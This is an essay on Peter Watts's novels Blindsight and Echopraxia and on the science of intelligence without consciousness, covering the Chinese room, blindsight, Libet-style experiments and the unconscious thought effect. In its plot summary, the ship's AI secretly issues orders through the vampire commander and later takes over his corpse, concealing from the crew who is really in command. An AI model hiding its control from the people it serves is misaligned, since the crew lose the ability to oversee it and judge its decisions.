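# Peter Watts's Firefall novels, Blindsight and Echopraxia, and the idea of intelligence without consciousness

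## The two novels and the question they ask

Peter Watts, a Canadian writer who trained as a marine biologist, wrote the two *Firefall* novels as hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science. Tor published *Blindsight* in October 2006 and *Echopraxia* in August 2014. An omnibus of both, titled *Firefall*, came out in London in 2014, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter*. Both novels take place late in the twenty-first century and explore whether a mind has to be conscious to be intelligent.

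*Blindsight* is the better known of the two. It was a finalist for the Hugo Award, according to Locus' *Peter Watts* (2008), and in 2014 it won Japan's Seiun Award for best translated novel. Watts offers the full text for free on his website under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy or adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they credit him and share it under the same terms.

### The plots

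In *Blindsight*, 65,536 objects spaced in an even grid burn up in the Earth's atmosphere on 13 February 2082. People call them Fireflies and assume that somebody has photographed the planet. A space probe then picks up a radio signal from a distant comet, and governments rush out a ship, *Theseus*, to investigate. The comet destroys itself while the crew hibernate, so they wake half a light year from home, approaching a dark body ten times as heavy as Jupiter. A vast structure there hails them in English and calls itself Rorschach. The ship's linguist, Susan James, decides that Rorschach does not understand the conversation. The crew raid its irradiated interior, kill one of the many-limbed "scramblers" that live inside and capture two more. The creatures are highly intelligent but, the crew conclude, not conscious. Fighting breaks out, and *Theseus* uses its antimatter to destroy Rorschach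 and itself. Only the narrator, Siri Keeton, escapes, on a journey home that will take decades. Radio traffic he overhears makes him suspect that vampires, an extinct human subspecies that geneticists brought back, are wiping out everybody else.

*Echopraxia* opens fourteen years after the Fireflies. Daniel Brüks is a field biologist working in the Oregon desert and a "baseline", the novels' word for an unmodified human. When a vampire named Valerie attacks a nearby monastery, Brüks runs inside for shelter. The monks are Bicamerals, who alter their brains and think together as a hive. They make a truce with Valerie, and when government forces attack with a tailored disease, the survivors flee by spaceship with Brüks and Siri's father, Colonel Jim Moore. They head for Icarus, the solar station that beams fuel specifications to *Theseus*. An intelligent slime has come back along the beam and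 coated the station. Brüks names it Portia, after a spider that solves hard problems with a tiny brain. It attacks, most of the party die, and Moore drops Icarus into the Sun. Back in Oregon, Brüks notices his mind sharpening and realises that Portia is inside him, rebuilding his brain. He kills Valerie and steps off a cliff. Over several weeks, Portia repairs his body and erases what was left of his consciousness. The body, which still has his memories, then gets up and walks east.

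Summaries disagree about how Portia infected him. SuperSummary's study guide to *Echopraxia* says that Valerie did it with a needle that she passed off as medical treatment. The fan wiki TV Tropes says that the Bicamerals infected him and Valerie used the infection for her own ends.

### Siri Keeton

Watts builds his question into the narrator, Siri, before any alien appears. Surgeons removed half of Siri's brain when he was a child to stop his epilepsy, and he came out of it without ordinary empathy. In the opening scene, he rescues his only friend from bullies by attacking them with a rock, and feels nothing in particular as he does it. One of the boys shouts "zombie" at him as he runs away. The friend is more frightened than grateful, and thinks the real Siri died on the operating table. Siri gets through the rest of his childhood by watching how people behave, working out the rules and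 following them.

As an adult he makes a living from this as a synthesist. He works with specialists whose augmented minds ordinary people can no longer follow, reading tics and pauses and reshaping what the specialists know into something their employers can use. He does not have to understand any of it himself. He says he can talk endlessly about "the irrelevance of semantic comprehension", but admits he has never been sure that the profession isn't a con. On *Theseus* his job is to report on the others: James, who shares her head with three other personalities; the biologist Isaac Szpindel; the soldier Amanda Bates; and the vampire commander, Jukka Sarasti, who speaks for the ship's artificial intelligence.

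Siri may still have experiences. He feels faint anger in that first scene, and by the end he believes Sarasti has made him human again. But he won't vouch for it. On the last page he recalls a crewmate's remark that zombies would be good at faking, and leaves the reader to decide whether he is conscious. In the sequel, as the SF Encyclopedia points out, Watts hints that the aliens may have fabricated Siri's whole story.

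### What the words mean

The novels distinguish several things that people blur in ordinary speech. *Consciousness*, or more precisely phenomenal consciousness, means having any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be the creature. *Self-awareness* is a system's representation of itself as a self, which may or may not come with experience. *Intelligence* is the ability to solve varied problems and reach goals, and an observer judges it by what the system does. A *philosophical zombie* is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience.

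A drive home from work can involve intelligence, conscious experience and self-awareness. The driver uses intelligence to brake for a cyclist and find a way round a closed road. The glare of the low sun and the ache in the driver's back are conscious experiences, and the thought "I'm too tired to be doing this" is self-awareness. A self-driving car can handle the cyclist and the closed road, and it even represents itself in a thin sense, since it keeps track of its own position and width, but we don't have to suppose that it experiences the glare. The driver's zombie twin would make the same trip, brake at the same moments and complain about the glare on getting home, without having experienced the glare or anything else.

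(Many drivers have also reached their own street with no memory of the last few miles. That looks like driving without consciousness, and it might be, but it might equally be experience that the driver had and didn't store. A lot of evidence in this area has the same ambiguity.)

*Echopraxia* uses the word "zombie" more loosely. Some of its zombies are people who lost their higher brain functions to a virus. Others are soldiers with an implanted switch that shuts off their awareness in combat so that they fight better. Moore has one of these switches, and he says it wasn't him doing what his body did while the switch was on.

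In the "Sentience/Intelligence" section of his notes to *Blindsight*, Watts uses "sentience" to mean conscious self-awareness, while most writers now use it to mean the capacity to feel. He also uses "sentience", "self-awareness" and "consciousness" interchangeably, sometimes within a paragraph. That is fine in a novelist, but it obscures the difference between self-awareness and feeling, since a creature that never reflects on itself might still feel pain.

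### The titles

Blindsight is a real condition. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, say that they see nothing in the affected part of their view. When asked to guess where a light is, or to reach for an object, they often do much better than chance. Researchers still argue over whether these patients experience nothing. The condition suits the novel because it involves a human brain using visual information that the person denies having, and Watts imagines aliens that do everything a mind does without being aware of it.

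Echopraxia is the involuntary copying of another person's movements. In the second book, a weaponised form makes victims mirror one another helplessly until they pass out. TV Tropes offers a subtler reading of the title, and I think a better one. The victims are puppets, and so is nearly everyone in the story who isn't a vampire or part of a hive. Brüks comes to suspect that others arranged every decision he made on the voyage. So the emphasis shifts from awareness to control. The Strange Horizons reviewer instead saw the book as extending the focus from self-awareness to logical reasoning, which the Bicamerals replace with faith and intuition. The reviewer complained that the most intriguing account of how they do this is in the afterword.

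### Where the idea came from

In *Peter Watts*, John Knych's transcript of a book-club session, Watts traces the books to a volume of natural history essays he read as a young biologist, edited by Richard Dawkins. He has forgotten the title and all of the essays, but he remembers the afterword, which listed biology's great unsolved problems, with consciousness near the top. As Watts remembers it, Dawkins observed that one can easily imagine a "meat robot" that does everything people do without being aware of it, since it is all computation, which raises the question of what awareness is for. Watts was embarrassed that he had never asked this. He also felt unequal to writing about it, with perhaps two stories in print, and didn't try for about fifteen years.

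Watts told the story again in a question-and-answer session that the Tor/Forge Blog excerpted when *Echopraxia* came out, this time emphasizing evolution: if an unconscious agent could do all that we do, what is consciousness good for? He told both versions from memory, decades later, so the wording may not be Dawkins's. In both, Dawkins only poses the question, and the answer in *Blindsight* was Watts's own. He couldn't think of anything an intelligent agent needed consciousness for, and he thought it would make a terrific punchline if consciousness were a harmful side effect.

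In the acknowledgments to *Blindsight*, Watts thanks his friend, the novelist Karl Schroeder, for conversations about sentience and intelligence, and calls parts of the book a rejoinder to Schroeder's *Permanence* (2002).

Schroeder's novel *Permanence* contains an answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that has had ample time to produce them. *Permanence*, an essay by the astronomer Milan Ćirković named after the novel, lays out the argument. Schroeder's characters study the remains of alien species and find that a species can travel between the stars for millions of years, but that none has kept its self-awareness for its whole history. One character explains that consciousness evolves to deal with unforeseen situations, and that whatever a species masters becomes instinct. People don't think about walking, and throwing a spear, which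 must once have taken a lot of thought, no longer does. Given enough time, physics and engineering will become instinctive too, until a species can run a technological civilisation without thinking at all.

The technology then disappears too, because machines depend on a functioning society and there will be wars and breakdowns over a few million years, whereas a crocodile only has to swim and eat. In the novel, the builders of an ancient civilisation called Dis foresaw this and tried to prevent it, but fitter descendants with no use for tools replaced them on every world they had. We hear from no other civilisations because minds like ours don't last.

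Ćirković thinks the idea deserves serious scrutiny, though he says he can see inherent flaws in it and doesn't name them when he sets it out. I think one weak point is the move from skill to instinct. Practice makes a pianist's fingers automatic, but the pianist's children don't inherit the skill. For quantum mechanics to become instinctive, natural selection would have to build it into the brain, and it's not clear what would drive that once everyone could learn it. Ćirković's summary also shifts from consciousness to intelligence, as though losing one meant losing the other, which is the assumption *Blindsight* rejects.

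Watts says that he disagrees with Schroeder's reasoning "at almost every step" and still can't work out how they reached the same general endpoint. He doesn't list the steps, but one difference is clear from the plots. Schroeder's character thinks consciousness is for coping with the unexpected and lapses when it is no longer needed. Rorschach and the scramblers lack consciousness, yet they haven't reverted to a primitive state, and they cope very well when a shipload of humans arrives unexpectedly.

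### How strong is the claim?

The idea of intelligence without consciousness involves two claims. The weaker claim is that intelligence does not require consciousness, so something could solve problems, build starships and hold a conversation without experiencing anything. The stronger claim is that consciousness is a handicap and a mind would do better without it.

The modest claim could be true even if the bold one is false. Bats and aeroplanes fly without feathers, but feathers are no burden to a bird. The bold claim requires showing that consciousness uses up time, energy or attention, and that its benefits don't make up for the loss. Consciousness might also make little difference either way. Biologists call a trait like that a spandrel, a by-product of evolution that selection never favoured for its own sake.

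Watts's position has moved on this scale. He told the readers quoted by the Tor/Forge Blog that he did not believe the thesis when he wrote *Blindsight*, and expected a neuroscientist to refute it within weeks. By 2014 he thought he might have been right by accident, because the evidence for "the spandrel interpretation" had grown and published papers argued that consciousness is not essential. But this supports only the modest claim, since a by-product can be harmless.

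In the novel, Siri states the bold claim outright. Drifting home, he decides that vampires were losing self-awareness while humans were stuck with it, and that the slaughter he imagines on Earth corrects an old mistake. He is alone and badly shaken, and a few lines later he says he doesn't know whether any narrator is reliable.

Watts is more careful in the notes at the back, where he speaks for himself. He lists the drawbacks of consciousness and remarks that hardly anyone has asked aloud whether it is more trouble than it's worth. People assume it must be worth having, since natural selection would otherwise have removed it long ago. He thinks they are probably right, and hopes so. He writes that the book is a thought experiment, a game of "what if", and "nothing more". He told Knych's book club that the 140-odd references after the story are there to protect him from nitpickers. The literature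 on consciousness is so varied, he said, that a novelist can find a respectable paper to back almost any premise.

Right after "nothing more", though, he takes some of it back. Our survival so far doesn't prove that we're fit, because selection takes time and luck plays a part. A thousand years ago, a dodo could also have asked why its species hadn't gone extinct if it was so unfit.

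## How the aliens, vampires and hive minds think

Watts told Knych's book club that he builds characters like chess pieces, to illustrate parts of the problem he is working on, and that every character in *Blindsight* embodies a different type of consciousness. Among the human crew, Susan James's four personalities share her brain with a few dozen unconscious modules that help with the language work. The biologist Robert Cunningham, who replaces Szpindel when he dies, inhabits his laboratory instruments as though they were his body. Amanda Bates commands robot soldiers that react faster when she leaves them to act on their own.

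Siri keeps glimpsing many-jointed limbs around the ship before anyone has met a scrambler, and takes them for hallucinations. Cunningham later tells him that an unconscious part of his brain had probably worked out the aliens' shape from Rorschach's architecture, and that the conclusion could reach his awareness only as images. Watts imagines the scramblers as doing all their thinking unconsciously.

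### Rorschach and the Chinese room

Rorschach starts talking as soon as *Theseus* turns straight towards it. It greets the ship by name, welcomes it to the neighbourhood and advises it to keep away. It speaks English, switches briefly to Mandarin, and sounds at different times like an old man, a younger one and a middle-aged woman.

James works out how *Rorschach* learned the language from the size of its vocabulary. It knows more words than it could have picked up from a few ships' navigation chatter, but far fewer than it would have learned from entertainment. So it has probably been listening to traffic inside the solar system for several years, and arrived after the age of broadcasting. Its grammar is good, with clauses nested at least four deep. Its choice of name also suggests skill, because a freighter also called *Rorschach* works a Martian route, and James guesses that other crews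 had remarked on the odd name, so an eavesdropper could learn what it meant and use it as a label for something unfamiliar.

The problem with the conversation is harder to identify. For four hours, Rorschach gives no straight answers except that the crew should stay away, and it mixes up its pronouns. James asks how it would respond to the prospect of lethal conditions, to see whether an emotional question changes its response time, and finds no difference. An evasive speaker might behave the same way, so she and her other selves start speaking to it ambiguously.

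Sascha, one of the four, tells Rorschach that "our cousins lie about the family tree" with nieces, nephews and Neanderthals, and adds, "We do not like annoying cousins." The first remark could mean that the cousins tell lies about their ancestry or that they lounge around a tree, and the second could be about cousins who annoy people or the act of annoying them. Rorschach replies that it would like to know about this tree. Bates takes this as a request for clarification, but Sascha points out that it is only a follow-up question. She then describes some nephews as "hard as Hobblinites", a word she has made up, and Rorschach remarks that she hasn't mentioned her father. Finally, she insults it obscenely. When contact resumes, Rorschach says hello again as if nothing had happened.

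James concludes that Rorschach knows the rules for producing English but doesn't understand what it is saying. Her test is weaker than she thinks, because people often let odd phrases pass, especially with strangers, and a speaker who only wanted to keep the visitors talking would have no reason to query a word. Other evidence should also have cast doubt on her conclusion. As the crew's probe closes in, Rorschach swears at them, guesses that some "high-priced consultant" has told them nobody is there, and says, "You think we're nothing but a Chinese Room." Then it threatens to take Susan first. It has guessed correctly what the crew believe about it. Michelle, another of the four, attributes this to rules too, and it's hard to see what Rorschach could have said by then to change their minds.

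The philosopher John Searle introduced the Chinese room in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rule book. People outside push questions in Chinese through a slot. He matches the characters to his rules by shape, copies out the reply the rules prescribe, and pushes it back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what the man does, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

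Siri explains all this to his girlfriend, Chelsea, and calls it a fallacy. She objects that the man in the room doesn't understand the Cantonese he works with. Siri gives her the standard answer, which philosophers call the systems reply: "The system understands. The whole Room, with all its parts." He says the man is just one component, like a single neuron, which nobody expects to understand English.

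Searle answered this in the same paper. Suppose the man memorises the rule book and does all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese means. Defenders of the systems reply can say that he now hosts a second mind, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle thought that was absurd, but it seems less absurd in Blindsight, where one woman's body hosts four people.

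Siri argues that the room as a whole understands, while James uses "Chinese Room" to mean something that understands nothing, which is Searle's view. Watts doesn't reconcile the two positions. If Siri is right, Rorschach as a whole might understand English perfectly well. The plot seems to separate understanding from experience. Rorschach outmanoeuvres the crew too well for a thing that understands nothing, yet the crew decide that there is no experience behind its words.

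Siri's life does little to support his side. When Chelsea is dying of an engineered disease, she calls him repeatedly. He searches through millions of recorded deaths for the right thing to say and never picks up, because he "couldn't find an algorithm that fit". Watts no longer seems sure of James's line that "pattern-matching doesn't equal comprehension". When Knych reminded him of it, he said that maybe pattern-matching does equal comprehension, since we don't know what comprehension is.

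### Scramblers

Cunningham finds no brain in the first scrambler he dissects. Nerves make up about thirty per cent of its body, but its skin has hundreds of thousands of tiny eyes that each focus independently, and he estimates that running them would take up nearly all of those nerves. He calls the animal "dumb as a stick". Later he finds that the nerves serving the eyes and limbs also do general thinking whenever the eyes and limbs don't need them.

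Cunningham thinks that inside Rorschach the scramblers also link up through its magnetic fields, so that each is a node in a network. During one raid, Siri sees a crowd of them tear one of their own apart. Cunningham thinks the raiders' equipment had jammed the network, and the others were sharing out what the victim knew, which was stored all over its body. He can't find any genes in the scramblers. Rorschach grows them in stacks and its fields help keep them alive, so it's doubtful whether a scrambler is a complete organism.

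Scramblers can also stay invisible to a person who is looking at them. Human eyes jump from point to point several times a second, and the brain suppresses the blur during each jump and covers up the gap. According to Cunningham, a scrambler senses the electromagnetic fields of the watcher's nerves, moves only during the jumps and stops before the eyes settle. It can float right in front of Siri without his seeing it. This fails when several people are watching, because their eyes don't jump at the same time.

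The suppression is real, but it only hides movement, so a motionless, man-sized object would still be visible when the eyes stop moving. It is even harder to believe that a scrambler could read one person's optic nerve from across a tunnel full of strong magnetic fields. Cunningham concludes that this scrambler must have worked out the trick on the spot, because the gaps are an accident of vision on Earth and scramblers can't have evolved an instinct for exploiting them.

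The two captives are just as quick. James catches them tapping to each other through the wall between their pens. The burst lasts half a second, and she has to slow it down to almost a minute to count the taps. On Sarasti's orders, she shows one scrambler a shape, gives the other a menu of shapes, and hurts them with microwaves until the second picks the shape that the first one saw. They can only succeed by communicating, so she knows what they must have said, though she never deciphers their language. Within six and a half minutes, they progress from yellow squares to shifting four-dimensional solids. Ten minutes after she starts them on arithmetic, they are predicting ten-digit prime numbers.

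None of this shows whether the scramblers are conscious, since, as Cunningham says, computer programs do such things "without ever waking up". The crew have two better clues. When James asks a captive scrambler to name the objects in a window, it lists a polyhedron, a star and Rorschach, but leaves out the scrambler until she hurts it. When Sarasti pumps oxygen into the pens, the scramblers go on solving puzzles as well as before, even though oxygen is poisonous to them. By contrast, when he then stabs Siri in the hand, Siri can think of nothing but the pain.

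Siri eventually decides that the captive left out the scrambler because it thought James was asking what it was aware of. But if it were aware of nothing, its list should have been empty. A creature that names everything except its own kind may lack self-awareness but could still feel the microwaves. Its steadiness in the oxygen doesn't show that it feels no pain either, because an animal can keep working while in pain.

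### Talk as an attack

Near the end, Sascha asks Siri to imagine that he is a scrambler picking up human signals for the first time. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The signal has structure and is dense with information, so it looks like an intelligent transmission.
2. Such signals are usually worth decoding. Relatives and allies send useful information, and even an enemy's messages can give something away.
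3. This one turns out to be full of people enjoying things, appreciating things and complaining that others hate them for their freedom. To a mind without a self, these remarks are needlessly recursive and have no translation.
4. Nonsense this orderly can't be an accident. Something must have disguised it as a useful message, and its only effect is to waste the time and effort of whoever decodes it.
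5. Relatives and allies don't do that. "The signal is an attack."

The argument fails because it treats deception as the only explanation. A message can be useless to one listener because it was meant for another. Most of the signals that leak from Earth are people talking to each other. Nobody intends them to waste an eavesdropper's effort, and the eavesdropper can stop listening. A robin hasn't attacked a hiker who wastes an afternoon trying to decipher its song. To conclude that a wasteful signal is hostile, the scrambler would need some reason to think that the sender had aimed the signal at it or gained from its loss.

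The conclusion makes more sense as an evolved habit than as an inference, because natural selection can favor a reaction without a good argument for it. If attacks are common and deadly, creatures that assume an attack whenever a signal is puzzling and takes a lot of effort to process may outlive those that wait to be sure. But this only works when false alarms use few resources, unlike starting a war with a harmless species across interstellar space.

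Rorschach's fluency also poses a problem for the theory. When one of James's personalities mentions people who come from vats instead of parents, Rorschach replies that this is sad and sounds dehumanising. It evidently has rules for handling talk about feelings, so by then such talk needn't take much effort to process. No scrambler ever confirms the theory. Sascha is working out what follows from Sarasti's ideas, and James, speaking from the same body a moment later, says that Sarasti may be wrong.

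### Vampires and the Captain

Vampires like Sarasti once lived by hunting humans. Watts told Knych's club that the cast of *Blindsight* had room for a mind like a dreamer's. A dreamer has experiences but doesn't question them or make many decisions, and another part of the brain does most of the processing. A vampire has several trains of thought at once, each with its own point of view and none under conscious control, as if it were always dreaming.

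Sarasti, the vampire in Blindsight, gives answers without explaining how he reached them. He allows one raid exactly thirty-seven minutes, and when Bates asks why, he tells her, "You can't follow." He also views data in a form that suits a hunter. To study Rorschach's growth, he surrounds himself with images of screaming human faces, in which 113 measurements stand for different variables, because the brain devotes so much tissue to reading faces.

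His results are impressive, but the crew can't always tell genius from common sense. He predicts almost to the metre where they will find scramblers in a vast maze. Siri is in awe, but Bates suggests he may simply have realised that Rorschach was constantly growing more of them, so a raiding party would run into some wherever it landed.

The vampires have seizures when they see right angles, a weakness called the "crucifix glitch". Watts came up with it on a convention panel about vampires, a subject he knew nothing about. He had been reading *The Cerebral Symphony* by the neuroscientist William Calvin, which correctly describes cells in the visual system that respond only to lines at particular angles. Watts supposed that in vampires, the cells for vertical lines and the cells for horizontal lines cause a seizure when they fire together. This would explain the fear of crosses without religion.

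In the novel, human buildings wiped out the vampires, and Sarasti needs drugs to look at a window frame. But a tree trunk also meets a flat horizon at a right angle, so vampires should have had fits long before there were buildings, unless only large, sharp crosses cause them. Szpindel says that, officially, geneticists can't repair the glitch without ruining the pattern-matching that makes vampires useful, but he hints that they may just like having a way to control vampires. Watts told the club that the vampires were partly a rude gesture at people who take hard science fiction too seriously.

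Sarasti may not be in command. The crew call the ship's artificial intelligence the Captain, and it normally speaks only to him, through a cable into his brainstem. In the final battle, he has a seizure, apparently because somebody has tampered with his drugs, and one of the ship's robots drives a spike into his skull. The Captain then takes control of his corpse. When Siri asks whether Sarasti ever decided anything for himself, the Captain uses the corpse to type, "U DISLKE ORDRS FRM MCHNES. HAPPIER THS WAY." This explains why the Captain would give its orders through a vampire, but not how much of Sarasti's thinking was his own.

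### Bicamerals, zombies and Portia

In *Echopraxia*, Brüks spends the whole story among minds he can't follow. Valerie has escaped from a research facility and works free of the neurological restraints her makers built into her. The Bicamerals are harder to understand than she is.

Watts explains the Bicamerals in his afterword. Human brains are so quick to see patterns that they find faces in clouds and purposes in accidents, and he connects religion with this habit. It leads to mistakes in daily life. But in quantum physics, which our senses didn't evolve to handle, the real patterns may be so faint that a less sensitive brain would miss them. The Bicamerals rewire their brains to take advantage of this, borrowing from strokes, synaesthesia and other conditions in which damage or unusual wiring can sharpen a particular ability.

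Watts is gloomy about real hive minds. He told Knych's club that letting brains communicate instantly, as Elon Musk proposes, would end in a "catastrophic implosion of identity".

The Bicamerals' discoveries look like revelation because they arrive in rapture and babble, without steps that an unmodified person could follow. An unmodified person can still check whether a machine based on their physics works, and a long run of working machines is a good reason to trust them about the next one. That record is little help in judging their idea that God is a kind of virus that alters the laws of physics. Brüks also can't use it to judge whether they mean him well, because it is evidence of the hive's abilities, not its intentions.

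The soldiers who switch off their awareness aren't philosophical zombies in the strict sense, because they fight better than they do when awake, which suggests that in the novel awareness gets in the way. Moore's claim that it wasn't him doesn't prove he was unconscious, since he might say the same if he had been conscious throughout but stored no memories. Combat is also a narrow test of a mind, because somebody has usually decided beforehand whom to fight.

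Portia, the slime at Icarus, thinks without anything like a brain. Brüks names it after a jumping spider that sees sharply only in a narrow strip and seems to plan its route by scanning a scene piece by piece and assembling the picture over time. He suspects that the slime does something similar, as a small computer can run a large program slowly. Such slow thinking is plausible while the slime can sit on a space station for years, but less plausible once it has to catch people who are running away.

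By the end, Brüks can't tell which of his thoughts are Portia's work, and this has become more pressing to him than whether Portia feels anything. Watts argues in the afterword that free will never existed, because neurons don't fire themselves and something else always has to set them off. This rules out a will that acts without causes. But many philosophers think freedom only requires people to act on their own reasons, and they can accept everything Watts says about neurons. Brüks complains that a vampire, a hive and Portia have been supplying his reasons.

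## Is consciousness useless? The argument and the evidence

Watts makes his own case in the "Sentience/Intelligence" part of the notes to *Blindsight*. It fills about six pages, with plenty of jokes along the way, but the argument has four steps:

1. Unconscious processes do most of the brain's work. Under routine conditions, consciousness just takes memos from them, approves them and claims the credit. A region called the anterior cingulate cortex even acts as a gatekeeper that stops the conscious self from interfering.
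2. Self-awareness is slow and uses a lot of energy. Savants do complex calculations at lightning speed without consciously working them out.
3. Awareness distracts. Someone absorbed in a sensation may miss a threat or an opportunity.
4. A mind that did the same work without consciousness would therefore be faster, cheaper to run and more alert, and it could win.

Watts makes a partial exception for art, which seems to him to need some self-awareness. This is only weak support for the value of consciousness, because he thinks beauty works by tricking the brain's reward system. Music that makes a listener shiver sets off the same circuits as sex or sugar, without helping the listener survive or reproduce. He compares this to laboratory rats that learned to stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a lever, and kept pressing it until they starved to death.

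Watts uses the dodo to answer the objection that natural selection would have removed such a burden. He adds that evolution has no finish line, so it has no winners, only species that "haven't yet lost". The reply is fair, because the dodo did well on its island until sailors arrived, and a conscious species might do well until it meets a rival without consciousness, as happens in *Blindsight*. But it only shows that consciousness could be a handicap. The case that it actually is one depends on the drawbacks in steps 2 and 3.

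There is little evidence for these drawbacks. Watts cites an experiment in which clever fruit flies lost out to stupid ones in competition for food, possibly because learning left them less energy for foraging. He admits that the experiment is about intelligence, not sentience, but argues that both use a lot of energy. He gives no figure for how much energy consciousness uses beyond the thinking that accompanies it. Distraction isn't limited to conscious minds either. A phone slows down while it installs an update because its processor can only do so much at once.

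It's also unclear how slow awareness is. The researchers Steve Fleming and Matthias Michel argue that it is slow, citing as evidence postdiction, in which a later event changes what people report having perceived a moment earlier. The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Postdiction and the speed of consciousness*, replies that postdiction doesn't show this, because people might see the first event at once and then misremember it.

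Watts also sees a possible pattern among apes. Orangutans consistently recognise themselves in mirrors, chimpanzees do so only about half the time despite having larger brains for their size, and gorillas don't. He suggests that sentience might be a phase that cleverer species grow out of, though he doubts the pattern is real. The test measures self-recognition rather than feeling, and three species are too few to establish a pattern. Humans, the cleverest apes, also recognise themselves easily, though Watts calls us outliers.

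### Choosing without deliberating

In 2006, while *Blindsight* was being copy-edited, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people make complex choices better when they don't think them over consciously. The finding seemed to confirm Watts's premise. He added the study to his notes, along with one researcher's remark that humans at some point began to decide things consciously and "we're not very good at it".

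*Can lies be detected unconsciously?* describes the original procedure. Volunteers read about four options, such as cars, each with twelve good or bad features. Some then thought about the options for a few minutes, while others spent the same time on an unrelated task. The correct choice was the option with the most good features. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) pooled six experiments by supporters of the theory, in which 62 per cent of the distracted volunteers chose correctly, against 31 per cent of those who deliberated.

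Nieuwenstein and colleagues then ran the experiment on 399 psychology students, under the conditions that supporters had said would produce the strongest effect. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word puzzles. They chose correctly 58.2 per cent of the time after deliberating and 61.9 per cent after the puzzles, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After the puzzles, they did about as well as distracted participants had in the earlier experiments, but after deliberating they did far better than earlier deliberators had.

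The team also combined 61 published results. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation and 45 showed no significant difference. The results favouring distraction came from small studies, which produce more flukes. Across all 61 results, distraction had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations. This fell to 0.018, effectively nothing, when the team corrected for the unfavourable studies that researchers had probably left unpublished.

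The idea still has some support. Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks (2015), in *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect*, found no benefit from unconscious thought in medical decisions. But Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt (2021), in *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect*, tested 822 people and found the effect in two of three experiments. In *Not Merely Experiential*, distraction improved people's judgements of possible roommates but not their final choice.

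The results don't favor conscious deliberation either, since three minutes of it helped no more than a word puzzle. The students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took only 23 seconds on average, so many may have decided while reading, but they were conscious while they read. These experiments compare more deliberation with less, so they provide little evidence about a mind with no consciousness at all.

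### Decisions before awareness

Watts told Knych's book club that the brain makes a decision "7 to 10 seconds" before the self becomes aware of it. In his view, the conscious self is only informed of the decision but believes it made the decision.

This line of research goes back to the physiologist Benjamin Libet. In the 1980s, he asked people to move whenever they felt like it and to note the position of a rotating clock hand when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, which began at least 0.3 seconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain had decided to move before the person was aware of wanting to.

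The longer lead comes from *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, a 2008 paper by Soon, Brass and colleagues. Volunteers lay in a brain scanner and watched a letter that changed every half second. They pressed a left or right button when they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A computer program learned to predict the button from patterns of brain activity. Two regions, one at the front of the brain and one further back, carried some information about the choice seven seconds before the reported decision. Scanner signals lag behind the activity of neurons, so the true lead could be up to ten seconds.

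Watts leaves out how weak the prediction was. The team's graphs for those two regions only run from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 60 per cent. Why Evolution Is True's *Yet another experiment showing that conscious “decisions” are made unconsciously* (2013) reports a follow-up that predicted choices four seconds ahead with about 60 per cent accuracy. Predicting a choice correctly six times in ten shows that a person is leaning one way, not that they have already chosen. John-Dylan Haynes, who led the 2008 study, was more cautious than Watts. He said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2008) that nobody yet knew where the brain makes the final decision or whether a person could still reverse a prepared one.

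*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) offered a different explanation of Libet's result. In this model, when people have no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another, their brain activity drifts randomly up and down, and they move when it happens to cross a threshold. Researchers line up the recordings by the moment of movement and average them. Because each recording ends with activity reaching the threshold, the average shows a steady climb, even though the brain wasn't preparing anything.

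The team tested this by interrupting people with clicks at random times and telling them to move as soon as they heard one. Their fastest responses followed a drift towards the threshold that had begun before the click. Nobody could have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict, so the drift must have arisen independently of it.

If the model is right, Libet didn't find an early unconscious decision. But random drift isn't a conscious choice either, and the model doesn't explain how Soon and colleagues could predict which button a person would press. *Probing for intentions* (2025) still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested.

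Both experiments also study decisions that need very little conscious thought. The choice of button has no consequences, and Libet's volunteers were told not to plan. They had used their conscious minds earlier, when they listened to the instructions and agreed to follow them.

### Is blindsight unconscious?

The best-studied blindsight patient, known as GY, lost most of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain in a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he lost all his vision to the right and used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some tests, he can almost always tell which way an object on that side is moving.

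Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), argues that patients like GY do have visual experiences, but such poor and strange ones that they don't report them as seeing. Suppose a phone buzzes so faintly in someone's pocket that they aren't sure they felt it. Asked whether it buzzed, a cautious person says no. Asked to guess whether it buzzed just now or ten seconds ago, the same person may usually get it right, because the faint sensation is enough for a comparison. Researchers often ask blindsight patients both kinds of question. How sure patients need to be before saying yes affects whether they report seeing something, but not how they choose between two options.

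In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply with an experiment that made the task harder on GY's good side until he did equally well on both. He still reported awareness 43 per cent of the time on the good side and only 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so he wasn't being generally timid, but he was worse at betting on the correct ones. Phillips can answer that GY applies a stricter standard on the blind side because the experience there is so unlike ordinary sight. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc, since GY's reports also vary with the stimulus within the blind side.

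Newer cases complicate both positions. *On the bright side of blindsight* (De Gelder, Humphrey and Pegna, 2024) describes a patient with damage on both sides who can slowly pick out coloured objects, especially red ones, and reports full awareness of the colour. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) warn that reports about the blind field can be unreliable, and propose eye measurements as a more objective sign of awareness. In slides from June 2026, Kronemer quotes a patient who said, "I had a sensation but never saw." It's hard to say whether that person was conscious of the stimulus.

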